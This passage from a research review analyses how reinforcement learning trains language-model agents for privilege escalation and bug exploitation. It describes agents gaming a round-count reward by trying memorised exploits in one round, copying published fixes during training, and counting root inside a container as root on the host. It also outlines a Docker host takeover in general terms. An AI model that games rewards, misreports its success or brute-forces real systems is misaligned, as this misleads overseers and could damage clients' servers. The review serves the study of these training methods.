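Other research suggests that the effect of hidden information depends on the student and the kind of information. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested models at points where their reasoning had gone wrong. Either the model or a teacher that had seen the solution chose how to continue. The teacher's choices raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference for models with four or eight billion. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) aims to show that extra information can benefit agents during training, and turns a stronger model's runs into hints that range from the exact actions to a short summary. Normann and colleagues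 tested only full solutions, so a vaguer hint might have done less harm or even helped.

### Three rewards

After the supervised stage, the agent practised with a variant of GRPO on new machines from the training pool, with at most 20 rounds per run. Normann and colleagues built the reward from three terms:

$$R_{\text{out}} = 2s - 1, \qquad R_{\text{round}} = s\left(1 - \frac{H}{20}\right), \qquad R_{\text{cost}} = s\left(1 - \frac{C}{540}\right)$$

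Here $s$ is 1 if the agent got root and 0 if it didn't, $H$ is the round in which it succeeded, and $C$ is the time in seconds that the model and its tools took. The researchers capped how much a very slow call could add to $C$, and kept both bonuses between 0 and 1.

They compared the outcome term alone with three combinations: outcome plus the round bonus, outcome plus 0.1 times the cost bonus, and all three terms together. Every version also deducted 0.05 if the agent wrote a response that the harness couldn't execute.

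Neither bonus can make a failed run count as a success, but the round bonus can make one success score much higher than another. An agent that gets root in round 4 earns 1.8 in total, while one that needs 12 rounds earns 1.4. If these runs took 60 and 180 seconds, the cost version would give them about 1.09 and 1.07. In a trial before reinforcement learning, 99% of successful runs took less than 272 seconds, so the cost term rarely separated two successes by more than 0.05.

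Normann and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have magnified these small differences whenever all eight runs on a machine succeeded.

They trained with each reward for 1,000 steps and tested a checkpoint on validation machines every 100 steps, with 100 runs per test. The table shows the success rate within 20 rounds. The starting model scored 73.2%.

| Reward | Selected checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
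|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome + round bonus | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome + cost bonus | 90% | 87% |
| All three | 87% | 79% |

Validation success fell late in training for every reward, while success on the training machines stayed high. With the round bonus, the final score was less than two points above the score before reinforcement learning.

### A shortcut through the first round

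The round bonus depends on the number of rounds, not the number of tool calls, and a single round can contain many calls. An agent can therefore earn a large bonus by using its first round to try every exploit that has worked before, without checking which weaknesses the machine has. If one works, the run ends in round 1 with a total reward of 1.95.

This approach works better in training than elsewhere because the generator's pools are limited. In one family, the agent must misuse one of 24 programs. The ten families took turns, so each family supplied about 1,000 machines over 1,000 steps. The agent attacked each machine eight times. If the generator chose evenly among the 24 programs, each program appeared on about 42 machines, giving the agent more than 300 chances to memorise what works on it. The validation machines used three other programs, so a memorised list would fail there and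 the agent would have to look at the machine.

Normann and colleagues interpret the falling curve in a similar way. They suggest that the agent came to favour short runs and lost the longer cycles of trying and recovering that it needed on unfamiliar machines. The results for the best checkpoint with the round bonus fit this explanation. It scored 90% within 20 rounds and still 90% within 60, so no more runs succeeded in the extra time. But the researchers inferred the shortcut mainly from the shape of the curves. Counting how often each agent tried an exploit before finding any sign of the weakness would be a more direct test.

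They conclude that developers should penalise time instead of rounds. The experiment can't establish this, because the round bonus had ten times the weight of the cost bonus. A round bonus with a weight of 0.1 might have been harmless, and a cost bonus with a weight of 1 might also have encouraged shortcuts. The results support the narrower conclusion that a strong reward for finishing in few rounds probably made the agent worse on new machines.

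### What 100 runs can show

With 100 runs per result and success rates around 80%, two results must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Of the six comparisons between the final scores, only the 12-point gap between the cost bonus and the round bonus is that large. Even that gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because if all four rewards worked equally well, the largest of the six gaps would still be at least 12 points about one time in eight.

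Together, the two rewards with a round bonus ended with 154 successes in 200 runs (77%), and the two without it ended with 170 in 200 (85%). A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The success rate was 83% with the cost bonus and 79% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is some reason to avoid the round bonus, but no good reason to prefer the cost bonus to the outcome term alone.

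The drops in score from the selected checkpoint to the last one call for more caution, because the researchers selected the checkpoint for its high score. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 85% throughout training, the best of ten tests would still beat the last one by about five points on average, through luck alone. Scores fell by five and three points without the round bonus, and by eight points with all three terms. These drops average about five points, so they may not reflect any real decline.

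The 15-point fall with the round bonus is harder to explain by luck. For any one reward, luck alone would produce a fall that large only about 1% or 2% of the time, though the chance of at least one such fall among the four rewards is roughly 5%. These figures leave out luck in training, since they treat each reward's single training run as typical. Repeating each training run several times would show whether the round bonus reliably causes the decline.

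### The final test

Normann and colleagues chose the cost-bonus model from step 300. They ran it ten times on each of the 12 scenarios, along with its two earlier versions and several other models. A later comparison of prompts included another 240 runs with the original prompt, which repeat the test.

| Model | Root within 20 rounds (120 runs) | Repeat (240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | 42.1% |
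| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no security training | 80.8% | 80.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 got root in all 120 runs. Within the first five rounds, though, the small model had got root in 78.3% of runs and Claude in 66.7%. The small model's training had covered nearly every kind of weakness in the test, which probably helped it find the right one sooner. Each success cost about 0.2 cents with the small model and about 18 cents with Claude.

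The trained model succeeded in all ten runs on each of the ten scenarios from trained families and on the scenario with unrestricted administrator rights. All eight of its failures came from the Docker scenario. But ten successes in ten runs don't prove perfect reliability. The model failed 24 times in the repeat. If the repeat had 20 runs per scenario, at most 20 of those failures came from Docker, so at least four came from scenarios the model had previously solved every time.

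Reinforcement learning added 17 successes, 11 of them in two scenarios. After supervised fine-tuning, the model guessed the weak root password in five of ten runs and exploited the unsafe backup in four. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in every run of both scenarios. Supervised fine-tuning had added 46 successes, so it contributed most of the improvement on this test.

Some of this improvement came from knowing how to approach the task without detailed instructions. With the prompt cut to a bare description of the task, the untrained model's success rate fell to 21.7%, while the fully trained model still reached 88.3%. Even with the detailed prompt and more rounds (60), the untrained model succeeded in only 47.5% of runs.

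### Transfer within a family

These results rule out one kind of memorisation. The model can't have succeeded by repeating passwords, file names or program choices from its fine-tuning data, because the researchers had removed the test's values from that data. Its success on new instances is therefore much better evidence of a reusable skill than a higher score on a public benchmark without these controls.

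The new instances required more adaptation in some families than in others. If root has the same password as the user, the agent can solve every machine in the family by trying its own password, so there is little difference between a memorised path and a reusable exploit. Finding a password in an unfamiliar file requires more adaptation, because the agent has to search and recognise what it has found. Misusing an unfamiliar program requires the most, because the right method depends on the program.

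Even in that last case, the final test may not have been very demanding. Its vulnerable programs are common utilities, and public guides describe how to misuse them, so the model may have learned these methods in pretraining. The best checkpoint solved every final-test run from the trained families, but it succeeded only 90% of the time on validation machines, which all came from those families too. The supervised model also did better on the final test, scoring 86.4% with Docker excluded, compared with 73.2% in validation. The 90% is probably a better estimate of transfer within a family, though it may be slightly high because the researchers used that score to choose the checkpoint.

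Qwen3 may also have seen the benchmark during pretraining, since Happe and colleagues published it online with recordings of attacks on it. Each run's secret was new, but the scenarios' passwords were fixed, and three scenarios use the same root password. A model that remembered this password could log in as root without finding it on the machine. As with CTF-Dojo, though, the model's memory of the benchmark could explain the improvement only if fine-tuning made the model better at using it. Searching the traces for logins that came before the agent had seen the password would settle the question.

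Research on untrained models suggests what the agent may have learned. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) examined why small models fail on the same 12 scenarios. The models tried commands at random, repeated them, and overlooked useful information in the output. They also lacked some exploitation techniques, even when the researchers asked about them directly.

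Probst and colleagues then gave two small models a checklist, reference documents, a step for analysing each output and a one-line hint about where to look. The number of scenarios solved rose from one to eight without any training. They counted a scenario as solved if one of three runs succeeded, and accepted root's password as well as root access, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Normann and colleagues. But the large gain shows how much a small model can improve when it searches more systematically and has the relevant techniques available. Training could have supplied both, which would be a reusable skill on machines with similar weaknesses, even if the agent learned few new exploits.

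### Failure in an unfamiliar family

Docker is software that runs programs in containers, which are partly isolated from the rest of the machine. A user with permission to control Docker can usually take over the host, the machine that the containers run on. The user creates a container with access to the host's files, then uses that access to become root on the host. Becoming root inside an ordinary container doesn't by itself give the user root access to the host.

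The trained model got root on the host in two of ten runs within 20 rounds, and in three within 60. The supervised model failed all ten, but a difference of two successes could easily be due to chance. Gemma 4 31B, with no security training from the researchers, succeeded in all ten runs, as did Claude.

The trained model recognised the opportunity and used Docker in every failed run. In most of them, it became root inside a container and then treated this as success on the host. In one failed run, it tried to give the container access to the host's files but did not take the next step. In another, it sent more than 1,000 commands to start containers and tried 384 logins over 60 rounds, but never connected a container to the host's files.

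Normann and colleagues attribute the failure to the small model's limited knowledge. Reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviour a model already shows, and a four-billion-parameter model may almost never complete this attack on its own. Training included no Docker machines, so the agent had no successes at this attack to reinforce. Gemma's perfect score fits this explanation, because a larger model is more likely to have learned the full attack in pretraining.

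However, Gemma differs from the Qwen model in pretraining data as well as size, and it used extended thinking during the test while the Qwen model did not. Size also doesn't guarantee success on these scenarios. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than both models, yet it got root in only 52.5% of all runs and failed every run on three scenarios.

Training may also have taught the agent a misleading habit. None of its practice machines had Docker, so it never had to distinguish root in a container from root on the host. When it became root in a container, it may have treated this as near success and gone back to the login checks that had worked before. If so, the failure came partly from its training and not only from missing knowledge. A prompt stating that root inside a container doesn't count would help separate the two explanations. If the agent then completed the attack, it had the necessary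 knowledge but had misjudged its progress. The researchers could also train Gemma on the same ten families and test whether it still solved Docker.

The agent succeeded ten times out of ten in the scenario with unrestricted administrator rights, despite having no direct practice. This is only weak evidence that its skills transfer to new families, because the scenario is easier than the closest training family. In that family the user may run one particular program as root and has to find a way to misuse it, while here the user may run any program as root. The same initial check reveals both weaknesses. In tests by Probst and colleagues, this was the only one of the 12 scenarios that GPT-4o mini and a seven-billion-parameter security model each solved without help.

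### Machines with no way in

All these results come from one small model and 12 scenarios. For 112 successes in 120 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 97%. This interval estimates the success rate over more runs on the same 12 machines, and is little help in predicting the rate on a new one. The agent's poor result on new families is based on Docker alone, which may be unusually hard for a small model.

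Every machine in training and testing also had a planted weakness, so the agent never had to conclude that it couldn't get root. Real penetration testers often have to report that they couldn't. The reward gave the agent no reason to stop a failing run early, because both bonuses apply only to successful runs. An agent that makes 384 login attempts when its familiar methods fail could lock accounts or disrupt a client's server.

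Normann and colleagues could extend the experiment fairly cheaply, since the two stages of training together cost about $121 in rented computing. For roughly $1,200, they could train ten more models, each with a different family left out, and compare each one with the untrained model on that family. They could also add secure machines to the test to measure how often an agent wrongly reports success and how much damage it might do before giving up.

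## Reinforcement learning on real software bugs

Normann and colleagues could generate as many practice machines as they liked, but with only ten kinds of mistake. Real bugs are more varied. OSS-Fuzz, the source of CyberGym's bugs, has tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, and Xiaomi drew on them to train the MiMo-V2.6 models it described in October 2026. The larger model, Pro, has about a trillion parameters, and Flash has 310 billion.

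### The practice task

For each bug, the agent received the project's complete source code and a compiled test program that feeds an input to the vulnerable code. It had to write an input that crashed the program and passed Xiaomi's check on the crash's type and location. It could run the program in a debugger, inspect the memory and adjust the input, as a human researcher would.

Security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks, compared with 68% for coding. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, with 16 runs per task. If the 4% share held throughout, each step included about 63 security tasks, or nearly 1,900 over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts. Tens of thousands of bugs were available, so the agent may have met most of its training bugs only once, whereas Normann and colleagues' agent had more than 300 chances to memorise what worked on each vulnerable program. Xiaomi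 also discarded any task on which all 16 runs succeeded or all 16 failed, so the model learned nothing more from bugs it could already trigger every time.

Unlike generated bugs, real bugs usually have a published fix that an agent can copy. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, agents asked to repair an old bug sometimes installed a newer release of the same software and took the fix from it. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted later changes from each project's history, and had a separate agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs in the final training.

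Xiaomi describes these precautions for coding tasks but doesn't say how many also applied to security tasks. A later version of a project can reveal even more in a security task, because developers often add a test that triggers the bug they have just fixed. Wang, Schiller and colleagues recovered crashing inputs for some of ExploitGym's V8 bugs from such tests.

### Whether CyberGym was in the training data

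MiMo-V2.6-Pro passed 94.0% of CyberGym's tasks, which come from the same source as its training bugs. Xiaomi doesn't say how it chose the training bugs or whether it excluded CyberGym's, so the 94.0% can't be treated as a score on unseen bugs.

The overlap could be modest. If Xiaomi picked 1,900 bugs at random from a pool of 20,000, about 143 of them would be in CyberGym. The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, passed 40.0%, and the new one scored 54 points higher. Even if the old model had failed all 143 and the new one had memorised every answer, those bugs would account for less than 10 points of the gain.

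But Xiaomi probably did not choose its bugs at random. Xiaomi and CyberGym's creators both needed bugs that they could rebuild and trigger reliably, so they may have favoured the same ones. In the worst case, the nearly 1,900 training tasks would include all 1,507 from CyberGym. The estimate also covers only reinforcement learning. The models had supervised training beforehand and learned from specialised teacher models afterwards, and either stage could have included more of CyberGym's bugs.

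Removing the shared bugs wouldn't make the test fully independent, because Wang and colleagues drew CyberGym's tasks from only 188 projects. An agent that practises on one bug in an image library learns the file format, the layout of the code and how the test program reads its input. This helps with other bugs in the same library, but not with an unfamiliar project. Xiaomi would have to withhold whole projects from training to measure how much of the skill is reusable.

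### From a crash to an exploit

Among the other security benchmarks in Xiaomi's table, ExploitGym requires an attack that runs unauthorised code, and ExploitBench scores progress through several stages of an attack. SEC Bench Pro is closer to the training task because the agent has to reproduce complex vulnerabilities from bug reports. The last three columns show American models that Xiaomi used for comparison.

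| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – | – | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | – | 79.1 | – |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

Pro improved on every benchmark. On ExploitGym, its score corresponds to about 160 of 898 tasks, up from two. Xiaomi calls triggering a given bug a foundational skill for exploit development, and these gains are consistent with the idea that practice at triggering bugs also helps with exploiting them.

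Flash did slightly better than Pro on CyberGym but solved only a third as many ExploitGym tasks, so skill at the first doesn't guarantee skill at the second. The two models had the same kind of security training and reached almost the same level at the trained task, so something else must explain most of the gap in exploitation. Pro's greater size is the obvious candidate.

Pro also trails the American models by more in exploitation than in programming. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Pro scored 71.9 and the American models scored between 70.0 and 74.0. On ExploitGym, the best American model solved 70% more tasks than Pro. This may be because Xiaomi's security training went only as far as causing a crash. But the American developers may also have trained their models directly on exploitation, and Xiaomi's comparison doesn't cover their training methods.

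There are good technical reasons to expect incomplete transfer. The sanitizers in OSS-Fuzz programs stop the program at the first memory error, but an exploit has to start from that error and keep the program running while it gains control of the memory. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore had to rebuild ExploitGym's ordinary programs without sanitizers. ExploitGym's agents are also given an input that triggers the bug, so they gain little from being good at finding one. If Xiaomi's security training helped on ExploitGym, it probably did so through related abilities, such as using a debugger and working out how a program handles its input.

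Brumley proposes training on the later steps as well. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he divides exploit difficulty into four levels: triggering a bug, crashing the program, reading or writing its memory, and running arbitrary code. A separate scale runs from toy programs to hardened ones. Xiaomi's tasks cover a wide range of ordinary open-source software but only the lower levels of exploit difficulty.

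ExploitGym also isn't fully separate from Xiaomi's training data. Its 520 tasks in ordinary programs come mainly from CyberGym's collection, and therefore from OSS-Fuzz. The V8 and Linux kernel tasks come from other sources, so success on them would be better evidence of transfer. Xiaomi reports only the total, so all of Pro's roughly 160 solutions could be in ordinary programs. In the original ExploitGym experiments, 107 of Claude Mythos Preview's 157 accepted exploits were in ordinary programs, 38 in V8 and 12 in the kernel.

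### Too many changes at once

Comparing MiMo-V2.5-Pro with MiMo-V2.6-Pro can't isolate the effect of the security tasks, because the new model also trained on a great deal of coding, tool use and design. Its scores also rose on benchmarks unrelated to security. On DeepSWE, it improved from 19.0 to 71.9, a gain of 53 points, which is almost the same as its gain on CyberGym. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex command-line work, it improved from 1.5 to 34.9. A model that improved this much at programming and operating a computer would probably write better exploits even without security training.

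The new Pro model already scored 58.4 on DeepSWE when reinforcement learning began, so about three quarters of its gain over the old model came from earlier changes. Xiaomi doesn't give a CyberGym score from the same point.

A smaller experiment separates the effects better. Xiaomi fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on traces from its own models, and about 14% of this material, measured by length, concerned security. The score on a small in-house test of triggering bugs rose from 5.7 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks, with no coding or design tasks, then raised it to 47.0. This 15.7-point gain must therefore come from the security practice.

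The experiment shows that training improved the skill the model practised. It doesn't test transfer, because the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Xiaomi doesn't report the small model's results on exploitation. ExploitGym might reveal little about a nine-billion-parameter model, since MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved only two ExploitGym tasks.

A better test would be to train Flash twice, once with the security tasks and once with more coding in their place. Flash's reinforcement learning cost $0.9 million, so a second run would be expensive but feasible for a company of Xiaomi's size. If the version trained on the security tasks did better on V8 and the kernel, that would be strong evidence that learning to trigger bugs helps with exploiting them.

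Xiaomi ran one test of whether its coding gains transfer to different tool software. It trained the model with four simple versions of the software that connects it to its tools, then tested it with three established products of the same kind that weren't used in that training. Average success on DeepSWE with those three products rose from about 50% to 66% during training. The coding gains therefore don't depend on one particular set of tools, but Xiaomi reports no similar test for security.

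### Training only the strategist

An agent that fails to trigger a bug may have chosen the wrong approach or carried out the right one badly. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) trains only the model that chooses the approach. This planner, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, writes a plan of at most 2,000 tokens covering where to look in the code, what kind of input to build and how to check it. A separate executor model, whose weights stay fixed, carries out the plan.

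Before training the planner, the researchers checked how much a good plan could help. With no plan, GPT-5.4 mini solved 23.5% of CyberGym tasks in a single attempt. It solved 32.0% when given CyberGym's most detailed information, including the crash trace and the repair, and 39.5% when another model turned that information into a plan.

The planner first learned by imitation to revise its plan after a failed attempt. It then trained with GRPO on 260 CyberGym tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the executor. For each task, it wrote two groups of eight plans. Each plan in a group had a different starting instruction, such as modifying an existing test file or avoiding the most obvious idea, so that the plans wouldn't all take the same approach.

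CyberGym's pass-or-fail result gave too little guidance for training, so Du and colleagues awarded points for the furthest milestone each run reached. They then compressed the points with log(1 + points).

| Furthest milestone | Points | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Wrote a PoC | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Submitted the PoC | 2.5 | 1.25 |
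| Server accepted the PoC | 4.0 | 1.61 |
| Program ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| Program crashed in the wrong way | 8.0 | 2.20 |
| Triggered the target bug | 12.0 | 2.56 |

The reward also included a small bonus for short plans and a penalty for invalid or timed-out runs. After compression, a wrong crash earns 86% as much as the target bug. Getting from a wrong crash to the right one adds 0.37, less than the 0.41 for finding the vulnerable code. Du and colleagues nevertheless write that the schedule keeps the final milestone dominant, because the last step is worth four points before compression.

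Suppose one of eight runs triggers the target, another causes a wrong crash, and the other six produce PoCs that the server accepts but that don't crash the program. Without the bonus and penalty, the target run gets an advantage of about +2.20 and the wrong crash gets +1.14. Training therefore reinforces the wrong crash about half as strongly as the right one. With a pass-or-fail reward, the wrong crash would get −0.38, the same as the other failures.

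The partial credit doesn't seem to have taught the planner to settle for whichever crash is easiest to cause. Across three executors with 200 test tasks each, tasks ending in a wrong crash fell from 62 with the untrained planner to 35 with the trained one, and successes rose from 352 to 431. The partial credit also helps when an incomplete repair makes the differential rule reject a correct PoC, because the run still gets most of its reward.

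Every method in the table had up to eight attempts per task. The second column shows an executor that had no separate planner and revised its own approach after each failure.

| Executor | Independent attempts | Own revisions | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

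Training the planner added 12 to 15 points, and each of these gains is unlikely to be due to chance. But the untrained planner did worse than an executor revising its own work. The trained planner beat that executor by only 4 to 7.5 points, which is harder to distinguish from chance with 200 tasks.

The benefit also depended heavily on having a record of earlier attempts at the same task. GPT-5.4 mini and the trained planner solved 120 tasks in eight attempts with that record and 91 without it, only six more than GPT-5.4 mini solved alone. The planner seems to have learned mainly how to use feedback from a failed attempt, which could be a reusable skill.

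### Strategies for familiar projects

The planner trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its executor, but its plans also improved the results of GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, so they weren't tailored to one executor. Du and colleagues present this as evidence that the planner learned transferable strategies. However, a remembered fact about a project, such as which part of a file controls the size of a buffer, would also help any executor.

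Du and colleagues kept the 260 training tasks separate from the 200 test tasks, but they split CyberGym by task, not by project. CyberGym averages about eight tasks per project. If the training tasks were a random sample, a test task from a project of that size would have about a 73% chance of sharing its project with at least one training task. Most test tasks therefore probably came from projects that also appeared in the training set.

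Mastermind stores project details in a separate record for each task to keep them out of the planner's weights. This reduces the need to memorise them, but the planner could still do so because training rewards any plan that works. Reporting results separately for test tasks whose projects never appeared in training would help test this without further training. If the gain over the untrained planner were as large on those tasks as on the others, that would be good evidence of reusable strategies. As it stands, Mastermind shows transfer to new bugs and new executors but not to new projects.

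### Finding and judging flaws

Two other projects tested their agents on code kept out of training, but they rewarded locating or judging flaws instead of exploiting them. The first, *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), trained models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters to find the files that contain a vulnerability. The agent gets a general description of a type of weakness and can run up to 15 read-only commands. Its reward depends mainly on how well the files it submits match the ones known to be vulnerable. The researchers report no overlap between the reinforcement-learning data and the test, which has 500 tasks from 290 code repositories. Reinforcement learning raised the largest model's F1 score from 0.198 to 0.223, about the same as GPT-5.5's. Supervised fine-tuning had contributed far more, raising the score from almost zero. The smallest model improved from 0.108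 to 0.135, partly because it guessed more, submitting 4.2 files per task instead of 1.3. The largest model scored 0.83 on repositories under 100 kilobytes but less than 0.04 on the most complex quarter of the tasks.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *VulAgentRL*, a system in which a seven-billion-parameter agent judges whether a function is vulnerable. The agent can query a map of which functions in the program call each other and how data moves between them. A correct verdict earns 0.6, naming the right type of weakness earns up to 0.2, and citing the same evidence as a stronger teacher model earns up to 0.2. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the agent called both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. On repositories absent from training, reinforcement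 learning with the full reward raised the share of pairs in which the agent judged both functions correctly from 26.4% to 37.8%. On a separate collection from 217 other repositories, the share rose only from 24.8% to 30.2%. That is a modest improvement on the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function, although the task is harder than this comparison suggests, because models tend to give two nearly identical functions the same answer. The untrained model judged only 9.3% of the pairs correctly.
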